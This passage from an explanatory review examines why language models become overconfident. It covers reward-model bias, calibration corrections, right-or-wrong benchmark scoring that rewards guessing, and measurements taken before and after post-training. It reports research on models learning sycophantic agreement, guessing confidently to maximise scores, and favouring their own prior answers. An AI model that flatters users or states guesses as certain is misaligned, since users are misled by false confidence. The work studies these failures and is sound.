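An answer given with 90% confidence receives a bonus of 0.8 if it scores one unit above average and a penalty of 0.8 if it scores one unit below.

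The table shows the expected calibration error of Llama 3 8B when it reasoned step by step. GSM8K contains maths word problems, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| PPO | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
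| PPO-M | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| PPO-C | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Across two models, six datasets and two styles of prompt, PPO-C had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did in 23. Accuracy stayed about the same. A version for DPO also worked well on some datasets. When a Mistral model answered TruthfulQA questions directly, this version cut its calibration error from 0.29 to 0.10.

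The corrections improved calibration more than they improved the models' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C had a higher AUROC than ordinary PPO in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did in 13. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from lower confidence in general.

The results also complicate the claim that preference training makes models overconfident, because the bias in reward scores is much more consistent than its effect on trained models. Ordinary PPO raised calibration error in only 11 of the 24 comparisons with the starting model. None of its prompts asked for a confidence score, so the bias could not directly affect one. Accuracy also often improved, which can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. When some training prompts did ask for confidence and the reward model remained uncorrected, calibration error rose in 15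 of the 24 comparisons.

Both corrections also treat a highly rated answer as correct. If raters preferred the answer with the invented 27% figure, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer, and PPO-C would add to the reward for stating it confidently.

Fein and colleagues instead found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The penalty on hedging shrank in all five reward models, while average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The same method didn't work for agreement with users, because it reduced agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

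Penalising one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty on long answers. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Hedges make answers longer, so the penalty may have discouraged them. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is another case of preference training without added overconfidence. An agreement penalty could have similar side effects, and a test that measured only agreement would miss them.

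### How strong the preference is in human data

The reweighting formula can amplify a bias only if the comparisons contain one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for such a bias in three large sets of human comparisons. They used a language model to rate how far each answer went along with the user, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table compares the ratings of the preferred answers with those of the alternatives.

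| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. For valid factual claims, the margin in favour of agreement was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Results were mixed for claims that deserved correction. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

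Whether people reward flattery, and so train models to flatter, seems to depend a great deal on who compares the answers and under what instructions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards flattery is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour the answer that repeats it. The high margin in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, fits that conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

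A weak preference can still have a large effect if training optimises strongly for it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If every comparison had those odds, the share of agreeing answers would rise from 20% to 26% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 5. A reward model could also learn from the many valid claims that agreement earns a high score, then give high scores to agreement with invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the human comparisons.

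Researchers trained a language model on scores from a model judge. They first looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to lead a judge to reward agreement. Claude Opus then wrote a marking guide for each value, from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with guides that emphasised each of 20 values and with guides that emphasised its opposite.

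After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the guides emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, as would be expected from the reweighting formula under stronger training. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce the effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

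### Comparisons from a truthful judge

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training on comparisons can make a model's probabilities less accurate even when the judge is always truthful. They started with an accurate model, which read a description of a robot about to push a cube and gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. They then trained it on comparisons in which a simulated judge saw what had actually happened and chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it.

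Training with the Bradley–Terry formula moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation described. In one case, the model estimated a hazard's probability at 36.7% when the true figure was 20%. More comparisons didn't help, because the solution training converges to is itself distorted.

To see why, suppose in a simplified version that the cube stops on target 80% of the time, falls to the floor 20% of the time and never stops at the table's edge. The edge is closer to the truth than the floor when the cube lands on target, and closer than the target when it falls. The judge therefore prefers the edge in many comparisons, even though the cube never stops there. If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the probabilities that best fit its choices are about 66% for the target, 25% for the edge and 9% for the floor. The judge chooses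 the outcome closer to the truth, but the formula uses those choices as evidence of which outcome is more probable.

Training on the same comparisons with a different formula, which accounted for the judge's rule, left almost no probability on outcomes that never occurred. This isn't a practical remedy for chatbots, because nobody can write down the exact rule human raters follow.

Training spread the model's probabilities more widely rather than making it overconfident, and its most likely outcome was still correct about 94% of the time. The main problem was excessive caution. With the same safety threshold, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. The experiment used one small model and one simulated task, and it left out the term that RLHF and DPO use to keep a model close to its starting model, so the shift could be smaller in an assistant.

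## Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Preference training favours confident errors when the judges fail to catch them. Tests with an answer key can also reward guessing, even though the key should catch every error. Most tests use binary scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses therefore never scores lower than one that writes "I don't know", and it scores higher whenever the guess is right.

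### Why a guess never scores worse

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. Under binary scoring, giving it earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore never has a lower average score than abstaining. It also never scores lower on any single question, because a wrong answer earns the same 0 as abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger claim that abstaining is never among the best choices. They assume that the number of plausible answers is finite and that one of them will earn the point. At least one answer must then have a probability above zero of being right, because otherwise the probability that any of them was right would be zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, even if the model knows nothing about the subject.

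Under right-or-wrong scoring, the expected gain from a guess depends on its chance of being correct. Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays gains only about three points, while 1,000 blind guesses on a multiple-choice test with ten options, such as MMLU-Pro, gain about 100.

### When a guess is worth the risk

Now suppose that each wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

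This is above zero when *p* × (1 + *L*) > *L*, so a model should answer only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

The table applies the rule to an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if the chance is above | Average score for answering at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

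Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If errors cost nothing but "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should again answer only when its chance is above 75%. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers. The preprint lists several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. If each question has four options and a correct answer earns one point, deducting a third of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth zero on average.

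No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. A student may also want a best guess where a doctor would not. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself.

### What popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common binary scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing tests. The other two were the leaderboards of SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Together they used ten different tests, nine of which had binary scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know".

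The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that measuring calibration can't replace a penalty for errors, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

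The review supports the claim that influential tests reward guessing, but ten tests are a small selection. HELM alone includes hundreds, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks which probably planted the bomb. The count of nine also includes tests in which abstaining makes little sense. For example, IFEval checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and a model that fails hasn't stated a falsehood.

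### The same test, two kinds of model

Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The last two rows below give the models' scores with penalties applied.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
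| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Right, among questions answered | 21% | 43% |
| Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −56 | −5 |
| Score per 100 questions if an error costs 3 | −210 | −46 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Both models have negative scores in the last two rows, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them.

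In a similar comparison OpenAI published from a separate run, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini in its reasoning mode answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

The gap in accuracy came more from how often each model guessed than from differences in knowledge. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and scored 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

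### From the score to the model

A test score can affect a model directly, as a training reward, or indirectly, through the choices developers make.

In RLVR, a program checks the answers. Its simplest form trains the model directly on binary scores, with one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. The reweighting formula from preference training works for any score, so it applies here too. For a question in the training set, it makes correct answers more common and shrinks the shares of wrong answers and abstentions by the same factor, so it wouldn't by itself turn abstentions into errors.

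Right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing because a model can learn a general habit of answering and carry it over to other questions, even though it can't learn an answer that it never sees. Suppose a model attempts half of the questions it is unsure about, gets 30% of those attempts right, and can change only how often it answers through training. Answering then earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. With β = 10, the formula multiplies the odds of answering by e³, or about 20, so the model would attempt 95% of such questions instead of 50%.

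If all the questions were about unknown birthdays, the same training would raise the share only from 50% to 51%, because a guess would earn just 1/365 of a point on average. Binary rewards should therefore encourage guessing mostly where guesses often succeed, as in multiple-choice tests. Developers use RLVR largely for maths and code. Only measurements can show whether a habit of answering learned on those tasks spreads to questions about people or research papers.

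A test can influence a model indirectly, even if the model is never trained on it. A developer can release whichever of two versions scores higher, and can choose training data and methods in the same way. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise scores throughout this process.

Their experiment with a simple safeguard shows how scoring by accuracy could discourage a developer from reducing errors. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention penalties. The error rates are calculated from the scores the paper reports with and without a one-point penalty.

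| Model | Right: before | Right: with safeguard | Wrong: before | Wrong: with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in the other. It also lowered accuracy in all four, because some of the answers it withheld were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it for all four models, but would adopt it if each error subtracted a point. A developer might also reject it because it requires two answers and a check for every question.

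### How current models do when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises errors. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and abstaining leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The final score runs from −100 to 100.

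When the benchmark came out, the leading models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which means it got about 12% wrong and gave no full answer to the other 9%.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

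hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

For Fable 5.2, this rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. When the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it held back. The rate is a share of those cases, not of all its answers. Two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, show how far the rate can diverge from the number of errors.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong, among answers given |
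|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% |
| Model B | 20 | 24 | 56 | 30% | 55% |

A user would see far fewer false answers from Model A, even though its hallucination rate is much higher. The rate measures how often a model answers falsely when it lacks the correct answer, so the total number of false answers also depends on the model's accuracy.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. They almost always decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

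Other recent models have moved towards answering more. Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its accuracy of 67.2%, up from Fable 5's 65.4%, was the highest Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured. But its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points.

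Whether that was progress depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Under binary scoring, Fable 5.1 set a record. With a one-point penalty it tied with Fable 5, and with a three-point penalty it would have done worse than Fable 5. Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1 on a harder set of questions, so greater knowledge can also improve a model's results.

### A headline index that gives credit for holding back

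Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, a single number that developers and journalists often cite. Most of the index rewards correct or completed work and gives no credit for abstaining. But version 5.0.1 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to avoiding hallucinations, measured as one minus the hallucination rate.

For a model that gets 30% of the questions right, gets 35% wrong and leaves the rest unanswered, this part of the index works much like a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. Another guess raises the score only if its chance of being right is above about 53%.

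For the strongest models, the formula discourages guessing so strongly that it can also penalize correct answers. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, roughly the results of Fable 5.2, earns 10.04 of the 15 available points. If it replaced one abstention with a correct answer, it would earn 10.00, because the same 12 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

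### Whether leaderboards made models guess

Binary scoring rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one, and a guess might be right. The 2025 review makes a good case that most influential tests used this scoring. The scoring caused today's confident errors only if developers chose models by these scores and those choices made the models guess more in ordinary use.

Developers pay attention to the scores. Google and OpenAI have published results on many of the tests in the review, and Kalai and colleagues cite the launch of Gemini 3, where accuracy was the headline result for SimpleQA, contrary to the intentions of the test's creators. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before the model's release. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" when a Meta model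 overtook all of Google's on the Intelligence Index.

None of this shows that a developer ever rejected a more careful model because its accuracy was lower. Three of the Nature paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may well know how the company makes such decisions, but the paper includes no records of them. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but says they give developers an incentive to build models that guess.

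Accuracy scores clearly aren't the only influence on model development. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Google released Gemini 4 models that rarely guess wrongly when they lack an answer. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Accuracy scores may still have slowed that decline, but this is a weaker claim and harder to test.

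Other causes could produce the same behaviour. Pretraining creates errors before anyone runs a benchmark, as other theorems in the same paper show, and preference training can reward answers that sound confident. To separate these causes, researchers could select the best model from one set of candidates by accuracy, select the best again by a score that penalises wrong answers, and compare how often each makes confident errors in ordinary conversations. A developer's records of the versions it rejected would be even more useful.

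The argument also explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. If the grader accepts hedged answers, "possibly September 10, but I'm guessing" earns the same point as "September 10", so binary scoring rewards the model for answering but not for hiding its doubt. It rewards hiding doubt only if the grader marks hedges down, as some model judges do. Otherwise the confident tone must come from something else, and preference training is an obvious candidate.

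Some tests that reward guessing may also be worth keeping. When a program can easily check an answer, a wrong attempt does little harm, and a coding assistant that tries several fixes may be more useful than one that gives up. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions with no stated penalty are closer to how people use chatbots, since users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. They also admit that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It ignores hedging and treats minor errors the same as dangerous ones.

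### Leaderboards based on votes

Some leaderboards have no answer key. Arena.ai, for example, shows people two anonymous replies and ranks models by which replies people prefer. An abstention doesn't automatically score zero there, because a voter can prefer "I don't know" to an answer that looks wrong.

The break-even rule still applies, but the voters set the penalty. Suppose a right answer beats "I don't know" in 90% of votes and a wrong one beats it in 20%. A model that answers with probability *p* of being right will win more than half the votes if

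0.9*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) > 0.5

which means *p* must be above about 43%. The voters have in effect charged 0.75 points for an error. But if a wrong answer can win a majority, as the invented finding about poetry and memory did, guessing always pays, and the incentive is worse than under binary scoring, where an error at least earns nothing.

Votes and knowledge tests can rank models quite differently. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 led several rankings of ability in April 2026 but came seventh in Arena.ai's ranking for text. On AA-Omniscience, it gave more correct answers than its peers, but it also gave wrong answers more often and abstained less. Its lower Arena.ai rank doesn't show that voters punished these errors, because a vote records only which reply won, and voters may have preferred the style of the other models.

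## What measurements show before and after post-training

If preference training and right-or-wrong scoring push models towards confident errors, an assistant should make more of them than the pretrained model it was built from. Most companies don't release the intermediate versions, but the developers of Tülu 3 did. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues asked four versions the same 22,267 questions: the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and the models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and RLVR.

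The questions came from TriviaQA, a set written by quiz enthusiasts, and PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. A wrong answer counted as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. For example, Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a mean of 0.987, but the capital is Regina. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from five assistants and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes rather than faults in the automatic marking.

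The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Tülu 3 version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident errors | Wrong, among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.49% | 0.28% | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 852 | 13% |

After post-training, confident errors became almost 14 times as common, because the model gave confident answers about four times as often and those answers were about three times as likely to be wrong. In a well-calibrated model, no more than 5% of answers scored at 0.95 or higher should be wrong. The pretrained model met that standard, but the post-trained model missed it by a wide margin. However, confident correct answers rose by 18 percentage points, while confident errors rose by less than four.

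The RLVR step rewarded the model for solving maths problems and following instructions, not for answering trivia. Confident errors on trivia still rose from 621 to 852, so the extra confidence seems to have spread beyond the rewarded tasks.

### What happened to errors overall

Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each Tülu version. They compared a closely related pair, the same pretrained Llama model and Meta's own assistant version, in their main results and again in a breakdown by question set, but the two results disagree.

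| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results: pretrained | 55% | 45% | 38 |
| Main results: assistant | 46% | 54% | 596 |
| Breakdown: pretrained | 39% | 61% | 23 |
| Breakdown: assistant | 51% | 49% | 672 |

Post-training lowered the model's accuracy in the main results but raised it in the breakdown, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Confident errors rose steeply in both. They also increased 10- to 35-fold in the other four model families in the main results.

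A rough calculation from the Tülu figures still shows that near-certain errors became a much larger share of the model's mistakes, whatever happened to accuracy. The pretrained model got 45% or 61% of the questions wrong, depending on which result is right, so its 63 confident errors were less than 1% of its errors. After RLVR, at least 24.6% of answers were right and at most 75.4% were wrong, so the 852 confident errors were at least 5% of its errors.

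### Controlling for length

The geometric mean doesn't remove every effect of length. Huang and colleagues also followed Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B. Its confident errors fell from 0.84% to 0.06% after SFT, then rose to 2.99% after DPO.

The dip probably reflects longer answers rather than a less confident model. The pretrained model answered in about three tokens, while the SFT version wrote sentences of about 10 to 13. Sentences contain words like "the" and "official" that the model could easily have replaced with others, and the lower probabilities of these words pull down the mean. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the pretrained one, 6.6% against 6.0%.

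The comparison is cleaner for Tülu 3 because all four versions gave short answers of similar length. The pretrained model's answers averaged about 2.5 tokens, and the later versions' averaged between 3.0 and 3.5.

The researchers also measured entropy, or how widely each model spread its probability over the first token of the answer, which doesn't depend on the answer's length. Entropy fell from 3.6 to 1.9, roughly the difference between choosing among 38 equally likely tokens and choosing among seven. Because the measure covers both right and wrong answers, it supports the finding that post-training made the model surer, but not that it made the model wrong more often.

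### More errors, more confidence or fewer abstentions

A model can make more confident errors because it gets more questions wrong, becomes more confident in the mistakes it already makes, or stops declining to answer. The table shows how each change could affect a hypothetical model asked 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong, with doubt | Wrong, confident | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
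| Gets more questions wrong | 38 | 28 | 14 | 20 |
| Grows surer of the same errors | 50 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Declines less often | 54 | 28 | 14 | 4 |

Confident errors rise from 10 to 14 in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that has lost knowledge needs different training data. If the model has only become more confident, correcting its probabilities may be enough.

Multiple-choice tests provide the best evidence that models become more confident without getting more questions wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and assistant versions of six open models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. It measures each model's confidence from the probabilities the model gave the four options. The table shows averages over the six models.

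| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Assistant, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Assistant, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

The assistants made fewer errors than the pretrained models, yet their calibration was more than three times as bad.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on MMLU questions and the post-trained model was much less so. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a single temperature setting corrected much of the miscalibration in a model trained with RLHF. A model turns internal scores into probabilities, and dividing those scores by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 95% and 5% into 76% and 24%. The same option is still more likely, so the model gives the same answer with less confidence.

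That repair works only if the model still gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling several answers to each question and measuring how much their meanings varied. This variation separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in pretrained models (AUROC 0.78) but barely better than chance in the assistants (0.51), because the assistants often repeated the same mistake. When the researchers resampled answers to questions that Mistral's assistant had confidently gotten wrong, it gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time.

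The Tülu results provide little evidence about abstention, because the prompts told models to reply with "only the entity name", which left almost no room to decline. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues told several assistants to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. This removed 75% of Qwen3 8B's confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. For Mistral's assistant, it removed only 8% of the confident errors and 3% of the confident right answers. Some confident errors therefore occur only because the prompt demands an answer, but others remain even when models are clearly invited to abstain.

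Abstention is also hard to compare before and after post-training, because a pretrained model only continues text and has no consistent way of declining to answer. Comparing two assistants, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, makes more sense.

### How the measurement affects the result

The two studies of pretrained models and assistants differ on how much the chat format matters. In the MMLU results, the format accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.16 rise in calibration error. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the rise in confident errors to changes inside the model, but their numbers don't fit that conclusion well.

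| Model | Pretrained | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the rise in confident errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Without it, the assistants still made at least four times as many confident errors as the pretrained models, so post-training had some effect of its own. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained models saw two worked examples before each question, while the assistants saw only the bare prompt. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that the text before an answer can greatly change its measured confidence.

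The chat format also affects the confidence that models report. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four options already chosen, and asked for its confidence in that choice. In one version the choice appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. Models reported more confidence in the same option when it appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

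The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy should have had the opposite effect and made models surer of the user's choice. GPT-5.2 also showed ownership bias, with a gap of 11 points for percentages. But the models were overconfident even about the user's choices. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the choices came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

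A simple way to counter ownership bias is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how sure it is. This makes the reported confidence more accurate but doesn't change the answer, so a user who never asks for a confidence score gets the same confident error.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in three ways on the same maths problems. One version learned from a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Another received rewards for correct final answers (reinforcement learning, or RL). The third wrote its own solutions while the larger model guided each token (on-policy distillation).

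The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. They first checked whether confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. Then they sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
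|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RL model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the four models'. The distilled model showed the reverse pattern, with informative confidence early in a solution but often higher confidence when it was wrong later on. At least for maths, it is therefore too simple to say that RL makes models overconfident. However, this study tested whether models were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and a model can pass that test while being too confident in all its answers.

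### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing training stages can show when confident errors increased, but it can't isolate the cause. The training data, method, reward and amount of training all changed between two versions of Tülu 3. The stages also came in a fixed order, so RLVR started from a model that DPO had already made more confident. Researchers need to train copies of one model on the same data for the same time, changing only the reward, to learn what the reward does.

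In *Know When You're Wrong*, researchers at Amazon trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same tasks with SFT, RL or DPO. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave each option. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

| Training | Accuracy, seven tests | Calibration error, seven tests | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA |
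|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 54.2% | 0.255 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 52.5% | 0.050 |
| RL | 80.6% | 0.135 | 54.4% | 0.191 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 53.3% | 0.172 |

On TriviaQA, the training method affected the model's confidence far more than its accuracy. Accuracy stayed within two points across methods, while calibration error varied fivefold. The starting model's confidence was nearly always close to zero or one. In a system that looked up an answer whenever confidence fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups from 25% to 31% of questions. The same change increased the SFT model's lookups from 2% to 84%.

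According to the paper's abstract, RL and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both produced much higher calibration error than SFT, but lower than the starting model's. The starting model had already been through RL, so the experiment can't show what RL does to a well-calibrated model.

The good result for SFT is compatible with the rise in Tülu 3's confident errors after SFT, because the Amazon training data included judging whether answers were correct and covered the same benchmarks the researchers used for testing. Ordinary SFT doesn't require a model to learn when its own answers are wrong.

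In a more tightly controlled experiment, Huang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, with a version that stops rewarding it beyond a ceiling. The ceiling is lower when the starting model is unsure. Both started from Mistral's assistant and used the same 3,000 comparisons.

| | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% |
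| Ordinary DPO, eight passes | 2,409 | 43.8% |
| DPO with a ceiling, eight passes | 1,559 | 47.6% |

Only the ceiling differed between the two versions, so it must explain the gap of 850 confident errors. This is strong evidence that the unlimited reward can cause confident errors under heavy training. After a single pass through the data, however, ordinary DPO had added just 15 confident errors, and the ceiling prevented 39.

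As the reweighting formula predicts, the effect also depended on how far training let the model move from its starting point. After one pass, the model made 1,701 confident errors under the loosest of three settings, 1,630 under the middle one and 1,595 under the tightest, slightly fewer than before training.

These effects are much smaller than the jump from 258 to 621 during Tülu 3's DPO stage. The Mistral assistant was already making many confident errors, and 3,000 comparisons may be too few to show the full effect. The jump in Tülu 3 could also have come from its particular training data.

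### Confident errors in released chatbots

Outsiders can't test the pretrained versions of most commercial chatbots. They can measure how often the released versions make false or unsupported claims, but not how much post-training contributed.

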